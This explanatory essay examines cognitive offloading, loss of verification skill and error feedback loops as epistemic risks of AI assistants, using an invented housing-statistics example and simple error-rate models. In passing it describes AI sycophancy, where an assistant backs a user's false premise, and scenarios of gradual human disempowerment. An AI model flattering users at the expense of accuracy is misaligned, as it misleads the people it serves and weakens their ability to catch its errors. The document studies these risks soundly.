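# Cognitive offloading and feedback loops as epistemic risks of AI assistance

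## What offloading, verification and feedback loops are

Cognitive offloading is the use of an external aid to reduce the mental work of a task. People have long offloaded memory to notebooks and arithmetic to calculators, and they now also offload reading, writing and judgment to AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Researchers count this among the epistemic risks of AI, which are threats to the ability of people or societies to form accurate beliefs and reason well. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) lists it beside persuasion and feedback loops. A feedback loop is a process whose output returns as its input. Offloading and feedback loops are linked by the worry that people will stop checking what an AI gives them and that the errors they miss will return as input.

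An invented example shows how offloading without verification can start a feedback loop. A volunteer at a housing charity asks an AI assistant what share of the flats in her town are empty. The assistant answers 8%, but the true share is 3%. She could work out the share in ten minutes from a register the town council publishes, but the answer reads well and earlier answers have been right, so she puts 8% on the charity's website without checking. Some months later, a reporter asks a different assistant the same question. This assistant searches the web, answers 8% and links to the charity's page. The reporter follows the link, finds 8% there, and concludes that two sources agree.

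The reporter has only one source. Suppose that answers of this kind are wrong one time in ten. Two independent answers would both be wrong one time in a hundred, but an answer and its copy would both be wrong one time in ten, so the agreement he found should not have raised his confidence at all. The volunteer's mistake was overreliance, which means accepting AI output that one should have rejected or checked. The reporter tried to check the figure, but the source he consulted already contained the error. If he prints it, a correction will have to reach his newspaper as well as the charity. This is a small instance of entrenchment, in which an error becomes harder to correct because people have repeated it, trusted it or built on it.

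### Why people offload

The usual definition of cognitive offloading comes from Risko and Gilbert (2016), who describe it in *Cognitive Offloading* as physical action that changes what a task requires a person to process, and so lowers the mental demand. Their examples are tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment.

Offloading is usually sensible. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* reports that external reminders cut memory errors by a factor of ten or more in some experiments, and studies of everyday memory also find strong gains. The drawbacks appear later, or when the aid disappears. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) had 172 people copy patterns and made offloading harder for some of them. This led those people to offload less and do worse at the copying,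 but they remembered the patterns more accurately in a surprise test. *The benefits and potential costs of cognitive offloading for retrospective information* (2025), a review of the laboratory work, reports that people who unexpectedly lose their notes also do worse than people who relied on memory from the start. *Get the unbalance right* concludes from studies of reminders that people tend to offload more than they need to. A shopping list is still sensible, because a shopper who will have it in her pocket loses very little by forgetting what is on it.

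People can offload more than memory to AI assistants. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists writing, summarizing, evaluation, planning and extended problem-solving. AI assistants also supply information that the user never knew. The writer of a shopping list would notice a wrong item because she knew what she meant to buy, but the volunteer had no figure of her own to compare with the 8%. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) extends the concept of offloading from memory to belief, to cover cases where a person endorses a claim mainly because an AI system endorsed it. The user's involvement can range from working through the reasons and comparisons that the AI supplies to adopting only its conclusion.

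### Not checking, losing the skill, never having had it

Verification skill is the ability to tell, without the AI, whether a claim or a piece of work is right. The volunteer has this skill because she knows where the register is and how to read it. She didn't bother to check it that afternoon, but she might tomorrow if more were at stake.

Suppose instead that she asks the assistant for two years and then finds that she can no longer make sense of the register. This is deskilling, a fall in a person's unaided performance (how well she does the task without the AI) below her own earlier level. A trainee who joined the charity last month and has only ever asked the assistant has lost no skill, because he never learned to use the register. Comparing him with his own past would therefore show no decline, and only a comparison with trainees who learned without the AI would show what he is missing.

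Studies can easily mistake one of these conditions for another, so Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes separate measures. One is "tool-removal cost", the difference between how well people perform with the tool and without it at a given moment. This measures what the tool contributes, not what the user has lost; anyone is slower at long division without a calculator, even if their arithmetic is as good as ever. The other measure compares people some time after practice, on new claims and without AI help. A group that practised with AI may score lower on this measure than a group that practised alone because it learned less, even if nobody got worse. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that people who had AI help with a set of fraction problems solved fewer problems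 alone immediately afterwards than people who had no AI help, and they describe AI assistance as displacing practice. Trattner notes that results of this kind do not by themselves establish a durable loss of skill.

Offloading also distorts people's judgment of their own skill, so asking them about it does not resolve the difficulty. The University of Cambridge's *Cognitive Offloading*, a summary of Risko and Gilbert's paper, reports that people who have looked facts up on the internet may overrate their knowledge and expect to score higher on a later test without help. But in other experiments it describes, participants who could look up whatever they didn't know became more pessimistic about their future performance than those who had to stop at "don't know".

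### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of how people who oversee an automated system lose the ability to check it. Bainbridge studied industrial process control, with some examples from aircraft, and asked what remains for the human operator once a plant mostly runs itself. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which is to watch the system and take over when it fails. Both jobs require skills that the automation has stopped the operator from using.

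The loss of practice is most obvious when an operator has to take over from the automation. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and in few moves, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. Manual skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent a long time watching may handle the controls like a novice. He will then struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction. His knowledge of the process fades too, since people recall readily what they use often. Classroom teaching can't easily replace that knowledge, because people come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what follows. He also has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which probably calls for more skill than an ordinary day does. Bainbridge also passed on a concern that the automated plants of her time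 depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation could not be expected to have those skills.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could not attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happened. Operators do not closely watch a system that has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log does little to help, because people can copy out readings without taking them in. The company also installed the computer because it makes these decisions better than the operator does. The operator cannot retrace the decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If human judgment was not adequate to the decision, it is unclear what he should judge by. Bainbridge also described a study in which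 performance fell with computer help because the operator still made every decision himself and had to check the computer as well.

Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge reasoned from scattered studies and from control-room practice, and she did not measure how fast the skills fade. Her analysis also applies only partly to AI assistants. A plant operator may have seconds to act, whereas the volunteer could have spent all afternoon on her figure. However, a plant that drifts out of control will usually move a needle or set off an alarm eventually, while a charity's website has no such signal for a wrong number.

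### The rate of errors that pass

How much a lapse in checking matters depends on how often the AI errs. Let *e* be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, and *d* the share of those errors that the user catches. She misses the remaining share, 1 − *d*, so the share of all answers that are wrong and get past her is

*e*(1 − *d*).

In a hypothetical example, an AI errs in 10% of its answers and the user catches 60% of the errors, so 4% of the answers are errors she misses (10% × 40%). If she switches to an AI that errs half as often but checks less carefully and catches only 20% of the errors, she still misses errors in 4% of the answers (5% × 80%). She has saved some effort, but her work is no more reliable. With an AI that errs in 2% of its answers, her work would be more reliable even if she checked nothing, because at most 2% of the answers would be wrong.

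She is worse off only if the share of errors she misses grows by a larger factor than the AI's error rate *e* shrinks. If *e* halves, for example, her misses can double from 40% to 80% before she is worse off. Once *e* drops below the old rate of passed errors, here 4%, she cannot be worse off while she has the AI, even if she misses every error. Judging whether users are safer therefore requires knowing both how accurate the AI is and how well they check it. In these terms, Bainbridge argues that a fall in *e* causes a fall in *d*, because people pay less attention and stop practising when errors become rare.

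The catch rate *d* also doesn't show whether a user misses errors because she doesn't check or because her checks fail to expose them. Suppose she checks a share *c* of the answers, picked regardless of how doubtful they look, and her checks expose a share *s* of the errors in those answers. Then *d* = *c* × *s*. If she checks three answers in four and her checks expose 80% of the errors in them, she catches 60% of all errors. Her catch rate drops to 20% if she checks only one answer in four, or if she still checks three in four but her checks expose only about 27% of the errors. A reminder to check would help only if she is checking fewer answers.

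The formula leaves out correct answers that the user wrongly rejects, and it counts a misspelt name the same as a wrong dose of medicine. It also assumes that *e* is fixed, which is no longer true once errors that one user misses influence the answers that the next user gets.

### How errors come back

A loop is self-reinforcing when each round enlarges the effect, and self-correcting when each round shrinks it. AI errors can start either kind. A user embarrassed by a wrong answer will probably check the next one more carefully, so *d* rises and fewer errors pass. The figure for empty flats starts a self-reinforcing loop, since every page that repeats it makes the next repetition more likely.

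The catch rate, *d*, can decide whether an error dies out or spreads. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each page carrying the wrong figure reaches two people who would each publish another page repeating it if they didn't notice the error. If they catch it 60% of the time, each page leads to 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 new pages on average, and the expected number of new pages falls to about 0.3 by the fifth round. If they catch it 20% of the time, each page leads to 1.6 new pages on average, and the fifth round is expected to add about ten. For a single answer, the same fall in *d* from 60% to 20% only doubled the errors that got through.

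An error can return by three routes, and the shortest is the conversation itself. The volunteer might next ask why so many of the town's flats are empty, taking as her premise the 8% figure that the assistant gave her. If the assistant explains the 8%, its answer will look to her like support for the figure. Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, makes such an answer more likely.

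The charity's website is part of a longer route that runs through published text and training data. AI developers train their systems on text from the web, and many assistants also search the web while composing an answer, so a published error can reach an assistant through training or search. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tested this deliberately, as she told Scientific American in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. She invented a skin condition called bixonimania, mentioned it in a few blogs, and posted preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) about it. The preprints listed a university that does not exist, stated that their contents were made up, and thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. Chatbots did not suggest the disease immediately, but they did after ruling out conditions such as conjunctivitis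 and allergies. After a peer-reviewed paper cited bixonimania as an emerging condition, the chatbots, by her account, treated it as better established.

This case closely resembles that of the housing figure, except that a person planted this error, whereas an AI produced the 8%. The claim that the citation strengthened the chatbots' answers rests on her description in an interview, which included no figures. She also does not distinguish what the chatbots had learned in training from what they could find by live search. Part of the loop was corrected when the paper was retracted after the hoax came to light, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*.

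The remaining route is reduced human contribution, which doesn't require anyone to pass on a false sentence. Suppose that residents of the town used to argue about empty flats on a local forum, where somebody would eventually post a count from the register. Now they ask an assistant instead and stop posting on the forum. Later answers then draw on older and sparser material, which tends to raise *e*, and a reader who doubts the 8% has less to check it against, which lowers *d*.

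## The case that the risks compound

Some researchers think that lapses in checking, loss of skill and returning errors make one another worse. Yang and colleagues give the fullest statement of this view. They name three main ways AI could damage reasoning across a society: persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading, and feedback loops. Under persuasion they include deliberate misuse, such as political manipulation and incitement to crime, and unintended harms, such as those of sycophancy. They claim that AI lets people offload thinking in a qualitatively different way from earlier technologies. They also claim that feedback loops, both between people and AI and among AI systems, can narrow the range of ideas that people and AI systems draw on. They think these loops already cause homogenization, a fall in the variety of ideas, wordings or methods across a group.

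The central claim is that the mechanisms "likely amplify one another, creating compounding systemic risk". Evidence about each mechanism on its own cannot establish this. People might often skip checks, and chatbots might often repeat published errors, without either problem making the other much worse.

### The premises

A case for amplification needs five premises:

1. AI takes over reasoning as well as memory. People ask it to weigh evidence and reach conclusions, which is also what they would have to do to check a claim.
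2. Reliance removes practice. People who seldom work through a problem lose some of the skill of doing so, or never acquire it.
3. People with less of this skill let more errors pass and are easier to persuade.
4. Errors that pass return in conversations, on web pages and in training data, where repetition makes them look like agreement.
5. Trust in AI grows meanwhile, so people check less.

If all of this holds, the process reinforces itself. Each round begins with users who are less able to check the AI's answers and an AI whose sources contain more errors.

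A weak checker is easier to persuade because she has little to judge an argument by except how convincing it sounds. If she can't read the housing register, for example, she can't compare an argument about empty flats with the actual count. If an AI can argue equally well for 8% and for 3%, the fact that it convinced her is no evidence of which figure is right.

Liu and colleagues argue that reliance might continue even where it harms users, because developers optimize AI systems for immediate helpfulness. A system can therefore do well by developers' measures while its users' abilities decline. Liu and colleagues regard this as a neglected form of misalignment, a gap between what developers reward in a system and what its users need.

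Bixonimania, the invented disease that chatbots repeated, is some evidence that AI errors feed back into human work. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) reports that researchers who relied on AI output repeated it too. A single planted error can show that this happens, but not how often. It may be common, given how much text AI now writes. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, cites an estimate that AI generates about 9% of US news articles in whole or in part.

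Most of the premises are empirical, though some contain a part that is a matter of definition or interpretation.

| Premise | Kind of claim | Tested in |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over reasoning as well as memory | Empirical as a description of use; whether it makes AI different in kind from older aids is partly interpretation | The cases that reliance is normal and that design decides |
| Reliance removes practice and weakens skill | Empirical | Does AI help weaken later work without it?; Do losses last and reach the skill of checking? |
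| Less skilled people let more errors pass | Nearly true by definition; the size of the effect is empirical | Do people catch the AI's errors? |
| Less skilled people are easier to persuade | Empirical | Can conversation with an AI strengthen a false belief? |
| Errors return as data and apparent agreement | Empirical, with formal models for the scale of a whole society | Can errors become entrenched across many users?; Does less human effort thin shared knowledge? |
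| Trust in AI grows, so people check less | Empirical | Do people catch the AI's errors? |

### What compounding would take

Suppose an AI would give 50 wrong answers in every 1,000 even if no earlier errors fed back into it. Users who catch 60% of these errors miss 20, and users who catch only 20% miss 40.

If users still catch 60% of errors, but every two that pass cause one more wrong answer in the next 1,000, the number of wrong answers rises from 50 and levels off at 62.5, of which 25 pass. If checking also weakens, the number levels off at about 83, of which about 67 pass. Weaker checking alone added 20 passed errors to the original 20, and feedback alone added 5, which would make 45. The other 22 or so come from the interaction between weaker checking and feedback.

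In symbols, let *e*₀ be the error rate if nothing came back and *k* the number of new errors that each passed error causes. The error rate *e* then settles where

*e* = *e*₀ + *k* × *e*(1 − *d*), which gives *e* = *e*₀ / (1 − *k*(1 − *d*)).

It settles only if *k*(1 − *d*) is below 1. Otherwise errors multiply from round to round.

The interaction depends heavily on *k*. The example's value of 0.5 is probably too high. If it took twenty passed errors to cause one new one, *k* would be 0.05, and about 42 errors would pass with weak checking, compared with 40 if none came back. So the case for compounding depends on errors returning in large numbers, or on returning errors weakening checking further, for example because a user who sees a claim on many pages stops doubting it. Better models also weaken the case. Halving *e*₀ halves every error count here, although 33 passed errors would still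 be more than the original 20.

*AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) derives a similar condition from a formal model in which AI systems influence what people believe and developers retrain the systems on what people write. Small errors grow if the feedback between social spread and retraining is strong enough, even when everyone in the model is rational and nobody is malicious. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a decline in human contribution, in which shared knowledge shrinks because people no longer make the effort that renews it.

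### Why AI may differ from calculators and search engines

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* grants that repeated offloading to other technologies could also reduce practice. The argument for treating AI differently starts from its breadth. A calculator does the arithmetic, but its user still has to understand the problem well enough to know what to calculate. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI systems can increasingly handle both the calculation and the reasoning about when and how to use it. A shopkeeper who has forgotten long division will still notice if a discount has raised a price, because she has kept practising the reasoning. If an assistant sets her prices, works out the discounts and explains them to her, she practises neither the arithmetic nor the reasoning.

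AI answers are also fluent and already put together. A search engine returns links to pages by different people, so the user has to choose among them and may see that they disagree. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it "epistemia" when plausible wording replaces evaluation. The user stops asking what the evidence supports, asks only whether the answer sounds right, and accepts or rejects it whole. The paper attributes this to the systems' architecture, which it says has no internal way to verify a claim or to hold and revise a belief. This explanation fits an assistant that answers from training alone better than one that searches the web and links to what it finds. But links help only users who follow them, and in the housing example the reporter followed one and found the same error on the linked page.

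Personalisation may also add to the risk. Social-media feeds and AI assistants can both rank existing material and generate new material, but an assistant may be able to tailor more of the next exchange to what the user has just said. If the volunteer objects that 8% seems high, the assistant can answer her objection with a reason why a town like hers would have so many empty flats. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) calls this closer connection between observing a user and influencing her "feedback-loop tightening". The paper presents it as a hypothesis about design and does not measure the difference between the two technologies. It adds that the risk depends on the system's objective. An assistant could use the same ability to show her why the 8% figure is wrong.

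Finally, very many people use the same AI system. Suppose that ten groups in the volunteer's town each use the register to work out the share of flats that are empty, and one makes a mistake. Its figure will differ from the other nine, and someone will probably ask why. If all ten groups ask the same assistant and get 8%, no figure stands out.

### Capture, hidden influence and disempowerment

Some related arguments describe harms that could occur even if most AI answers were right. Wihbey (2024), in *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy*, warns of epistemic capture or lock-in. (Strictly, lock-in is the extreme case of entrenchment, in which new evidence no longer shifts a shared belief.) AI systems learn from past records, but democratic life often depends on knowledge that people have never written down and preferences they have not yet revealed. Public knowledge could also increasingly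 become a by-product of AI. Wihbey examines this danger in journalism, content moderation and polling. In an invented example, an AI might accurately estimate what a town's residents used to think about housing but miss the opinion they are forming now that rents have just doubled. Checking the estimate against old surveys would not reveal the error.

He, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas*, look at influence that begins before any user asks a question. They describe AI as a producer, mediator and receiver of information, and argue that hidden influences in its development could become dangerous once social dynamics amplify them. They include effects on morality as well as on knowledge, and think early intervention may reverse the consequences. A user who verified every figure could still miss a hidden influence if it affected which topics or values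 the answers favoured. Wihbey is a co-author, and two others, Zhonghao He and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, also worked on the paper by Yang and colleagues, so agreement among these works is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected groups would be.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest why people might not stop the process even if they disliked it. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests both because people vote and choose what to buy and because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. If AI replaces that work, there is less pressure on these systems to serve people. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, has little incentive to keep representing its citizens. A company that insists on strict human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and companies that profit from replacing people can use their wealth to influence law and public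 opinion. They call the outcome gradual disempowerment and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

In their account, skills could also disappear early because firms and individuals have less incentive to invest in abilities that they expect AI to take over. If the housing charity expects assistants to handle the register soon, it may stop teaching trainees to read it before any assistant can do so reliably. The charity would then depend more on the assistant because fewer people could read the register.

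*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, objects that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. This objection matters a lot for disempowerment, which requires AI to outcompete people almost everywhere. It matters less for the argument about checking, because an AI that stopped improving would still make errors and its users would still lose practice. For both arguments, there is little evidence so far about how gradual harm would unfold, and Liu and colleagues describe it as especially limited at the level of individuals.

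### Losing the ability to notice

Holders of this view most fear that people will lose the ability to notice the decline and correct it. Engineers still know how to inspect other bridges after one collapses, but a decline in checking damages the ability people need to detect it. If nobody in the town can read the register any more, the published figures may all agree and nobody will see a problem. Yang and colleagues therefore urge action before institutions lose the capacity to respond, which they think may also matter for risks unrelated to AI. Marchal and colleagues warn that human peer review of AI systems' work could become obsolete, and they note that developers are already building AI peer reviewers.

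*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) predicts that AI will displace human authorities because it is always available and seems expert. It also predicts that people will give up on finding out what is true, and will lose trust in means of verification just as they need them more. These two predictions are in tension. If distrust extended to AI as well, people would accept fewer of its errors but also reject many of its correct answers, and the premise that trust in AI keeps growing would fail.

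Experts do not all expect decline. *The ‘father of the internet’ and hundreds of tech experts worry* (Duffy, CNN, 2025) reports on an Elon University survey of 301 technology leaders, analysts and academics. Half expected AI to change humanity equally for better and worse, 23% mostly for worse and 16% mostly for better. They predicted that by 2035 AI would have a mostly negative effect on people's capacity and willingness to think deeply, but a mostly positive one on decision-making and problem-solving. These are forecasts, and the respondents may have been picturing people who still have AI to help them.

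Yang and colleagues concede that AI could improve human reasoning to an unprecedented degree, but say this will not happen by default. Forethought, a research organization, argues that feedback loops could easily lead to much better outcomes as well as much worse ones. People who can tell reliable methods from unreliable ones may choose AI tools that sharpen their judgment, and will then choose their next tools better. People without that ability may prefer a tool that flatters them and never learn that it has misled them.

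## The cases that reliance is normal and that design decides

On two rival views, people hand much of their thinking to AI, but this need not harm their judgment. On the first, asking an AI is an ordinary division of cognitive labour, much like asking a doctor. On the second, AI can weaken or strengthen people's thinking, depending on how developers build it and how people use it.

### Trusting what one cannot check

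*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) provides the philosophical basis for treating reliance as normal, although it is about reliance on human experts. Hardwig lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of them, but not for all.

A layperson can have a different kind of reason for a belief. Suppose a cardiologist has evidence about the cause of a patient's irregular heartbeat. The patient lacks this evidence but has good reasons to think she has it, because he knows she is trained and has examined him. Hardwig argues that this makes the patient's belief rational, even if he could not carry out the examination, judge how well she did it or understand her explanation. Otherwise, Hardwig points out, people's beliefs would become less rational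 as their culture learned more, since each person can hold only a little of the evidence.

Hardwig also argues that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. Someone who tried to be independent about everything would end up with crude and untested beliefs. A patient who reads a little and then diagnoses himself will usually do worse than a mediocre doctor. Only someone with a doctor's training can tell whether an objection he raises is a good one, and to compare doctors he mostly has to ask other doctors.

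Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. About fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting the data. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number, and no one person could have done the experiment. Scientists repeat one another's experiments only when the result is important and something about it looks wrong.

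On this account, it was normal for the charity volunteer to rely on a source for the share of empty flats. The account also explains what went wrong, because Hardwig says that a chain of trust is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. The reporter trusted the charity and the charity trusted the assistant, but nobody in the chain had looked at the register. Hardwig's patient relies on the doctor having done the necessary work. An assistant can produce a plausible figure without consulting anything, so although its past accuracy may be a good reason to trust it, that reason differs from the patient's.

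Hardwig also says a layperson may reject an expert who is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the arguments directly. A user who can't test an AI's answers has a similar reason to ask whether its developer profits from pleasing her.

### Judging the whole system

The philosopher Andy Clark goes further and questions the line between a thinker and her tools. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) defend "active externalism", the view that a person's surroundings can play an active part in her thinking. Their parity principle holds that a process outside the head is part of her thinking if we would call it thinking had it happened inside. The later paper *Extended active inference* presents the principle as a guard against prejudice in favour of biology.

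Their best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he learns in a notebook and looks things up in it as other people search their memories. Clark and Chalmers count the notebook as part of his mind because he always has it with him, consults it easily and trusts it automatically. Someone who agrees will see little point in testing Otto without his notebook or an AI user without her AI.

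Clark and two colleagues have since discussed large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in relation to the extended mind (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025, *ChatGPT, extended*). Unlike an assistant's answers, everything in Otto's notebook is there because he once accepted it. Clark and Chalmers mention this condition but are not sure that it is necessary. The 8% figure was new to the volunteer, so trusting it was unlike trusting her own note. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) coins the word "midtended" for work done with generative AI, which it places between deliberate creation and ordinary extension of the mind.

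*Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* explains that research on distributed cognition studies how people, tools and established practices share the work of thinking. On this approach, one should evaluate the whole system, including anyone who checks the work after the user has seen it.

Suppose an assistant errs in 5% of its answers. A careful user who catches 60% of the errors still misses errors in 2% of the answers. A careless user catches none, but if a second checker, such as a colleague, an outside expert or another AI, then catches 90% of them, errors remain in 0.5%. The careless user's final work is more reliable, even though she has no verification skill.

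The result changes if the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the assistant. Suppose it misses half of the errors because it would have made them itself, and catches 90% of the rest. Errors then remain in 2.75% of the answers, which is worse than the careful user managed alone. Passing the checking to another AI is therefore safe only if its errors differ enough from the assistant's, which has to be tested in trials.

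There is also a limit to how many people can defer. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén argues that thinking for oneself remains the right ideal for experts, even though inquiry is social. The volunteer may safely forget how to read the housing register if the town's housing officer can still read it. If the officer also loses the skill, or nobody trains to replace him, the chain of trust no longer leads to anyone who has the evidence.

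### Writing, calculators and search

People have worried about earlier aids to thinking too. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make learners forgetful and let them seem wise without being wise. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, say that the printing press, the telephone and the internet provoked similar fears. In their account, writing extended memory, printing spread knowledge, and the calculator raised the standard expected of mathematicians. They conclude that so many failed predictions of decline should make people less confident in the next one.

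This is some evidence, but it is weaker than it looks, because Kallel and El Louadi give no measurements of these outcomes. Socrates may also have been right that people who can write things down memorize less, even though later generations mostly rejected the idea that this is a great loss. However, New Scientist links to research suggesting that people remember information better after noting it down. Kallel and El Louadi also say that people and institutions adapted. Schools, for example, still teach arithmetic. If earlier tools did little harm because people worked to keep important skills, that history is no reason to stop doing so.

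Search engines offer a better test because psychologists have studied their effects in the laboratory. In 2011, Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published four experiments on the Google effect, the tendency to forget information that one expects to find online. People remembered trivia less well if they believed a computer had saved it, and telling them to memorize it made no significant difference. They also remembered which folder held a statement better than they remembered the statement. In another experiment, difficult trivia questions made people slower to respond to words such as "Google", which the researchers took as a sign that the questions had made them think of computers.

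Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. In 2018, Camerer and colleagues tried to replicate 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, including one from this study, which failed to replicate. A 2020 attempt that followed the original researchers' recommendations also found no conclusive evidence. Both attempts repeated the experiment on responses to computer words, so they did not test the claims about memory. Schooler and Storm did reproduce the memory effect, but only in people who had already seen that saved information would remain available. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 35 studies, Gong and Yang also found support for an effect of frequent internet searching on memory, though it was weaker in people who knew more to begin with.

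People seem to remember less when they have good reason to expect to be able to look something up. This can even be useful. Storm and Stone found that people who had saved one file were better at remembering the material they studied next. But relying on stored information can also introduce errors into memory. When Risko and colleagues secretly altered information that people had stored, the people often failed to notice and came to remember the false version.

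These experiments test memory for facts, so they provide little evidence about what happens when people hand over reasoning. Kallel and El Louadi also distinguish AI from earlier tools by its ability to take over the reasoning itself. AI differs in accuracy too. A calculator is almost never wrong, so its users lose little by not checking it. The analogy therefore works well for tasks in which an AI is about as reliable as a calculator and the user can still tell whether she asked the right question, but it works poorly where the AI often errs and the user has also handed over the reasoning that would expose its errors.

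### True beliefs without control

Some philosophers would object to certain kinds of reliance even if the whole system were accurate, because they are concerned about epistemic agency, people's control over how they form and revise their beliefs. In *AI and Epistemic Agency*, Coeckelbergh (2025) argues that AI can weaken this control. He imagines Claire, who grew up in a racist environment and now wants to give up the belief that white people are superior because she has learned that it has no scientific basis. A manipulator could use AI to target her with propaganda. Her social-media feed could also surround her with people who share the belief, without anyone intending this. Or AI might show her a correlation between skin colour and success, which could tempt her to keep the belief even though correlation does not establish cause. Claire could still change her mind, but keeping the old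 belief would take less effort.

Reliance can be a problem even when the resulting belief is true, so someone who thinks reliance is normal can't always blame the error, as they could with Claire's false belief. Suppose the volunteer's next assistant is always right about housing. She now believes the correct figure of 3%, but she would have believed 30% just as readily. If a landlord challenges the figure, she can only cite the assistant. Coeckelbergh doubts that people can be responsible for beliefs formed in ways they couldn't control. He also worries that some people and organizations have more power than others to define what counts as true. Both worries could apply to the volunteer, even though the assistant has told her nothing false.

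Hardwig's essay suggests an answer. He says he chooses where to be intellectually independent and regards deferring elsewhere as a rational response to his own limits. The volunteer likewise keeps some control if she chose the assistant for good reasons and would stop trusting it if those reasons no longer held. Coeckelbergh's view allows for this answer, since he does not think people must question every belief and leaves reliance on experts for separate treatment.

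The answer is convincing only if the volunteer had something else to turn to and could notice if the assistant became unreliable. Otherwise her original choice gives her little control over what she believes now. Two people could also agree that a system is reliable and still disagree about whether it is good for people to depend on it so completely. That disagreement is about values, so counting right and wrong answers can't settle it.

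### Knowing when not to help

People who emphasize design think AI could do its work without leaving its users so dependent. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Thought* (Sarkar, 2025), a talk by a Microsoft researcher, asks how AI might help people think better as well as get the job done. Liu and colleagues, whose experiments found that people did worse on their own after AI help, compare current assistants unfavourably with human mentors. A mentor who noticed that a student kept asking for solutions would eventually stop supplying them and talk to the student about learning. Current assistants rarely refuse to help except for safety reasons.

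This comparison draws on research into what the psychologist Robert Bjork called desirable difficulties, which are conditions that make practice slower or more prone to error but help people later remember and use what they learned. Trying to recall a foreign word before turning over the flashcard is harder than reading both sides, but it makes the word easier to recall a week later. Spreading practice over several days can feel less productive than cramming, but people usually remember more afterwards. How well people perform during practice is therefore a poor guide to how much they are learning. However, learners must be able to overcome the difficulty. A beginner who doesn't know what a fraction is will learn little from struggling with one alone.

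Tutors therefore have to decide when to help and when to hold back, a problem that the learning researchers Koedinger and Aleven call the assistance dilemma. Suppose a student is stuck on 5/6 − 1/3. Giving the answer immediately takes away the practice, but saying nothing may leave the student to guess or give up. The tutor could suggest rewriting 1/3 as 2/6, which leaves the student some of the work but gives away the main step to one who would have found it a minute later. An AI assistant must also work out whether its user wants to learn at all, since an accountant who needs a total by noon will not want a hint.

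An assistant could apply the same idea to checking. When the volunteer asks about empty flats, it could tell her which column of the register to read and let her work out the share. This would take her ten minutes, but she would practise a skill she might need when the assistant is wrong.

Liu and colleagues' second experiment offers some evidence that the way people use AI matters. Of the participants who had an AI while practising fractions, 61% said they used it mainly to get answers, 27% to get hints or clarifications, and 12% not at all. When they later worked alone, those who had sought answers solved 65% of the problems on average. Those who had sought hints solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% in a comparison group that never had the AI.

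But people chose how to use the AI, so the hints may not have caused the difference, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The participants who said they had not used it solved 89%, well above the comparison group, although both groups had practised without AI help. There were only 37 non-users, so some of that gap may be due to chance, but they were probably also more able or more motivated. The people who asked for hints may likewise have differed from those who asked for answers. The groups had performed similarly on a test beforehand, but it had only three easy problems.

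### Who would choose the harder tool

Most of these people wanted answers, which is a problem for the design view. Their pay did not depend on how many problems they solved, so they had little reason to want anything else, but many people at work or school are in a hurry and may want answers too. Kallel and El Louadi argue that no private developer has an incentive to make its own product worse, and that a developer that does so alone will lose to its competitors. They are discussing a proposal to limit the accuracy of AI, but a company whose assistant gives hints could face the same problem if a rival's assistant gives answers.

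One reply is that people do pay for difficulty when they want to learn. A learner driver buys lessons even though a taxi would be an easier way across town. The customer may also be a school or an employer that wants students or staff who can work without help. Kallel and El Louadi note that governing AI within particular sectors may be feasible even if global limits are not, since several professions already have rules about how their members give advice. They also suggest usage warnings like those on medicines.

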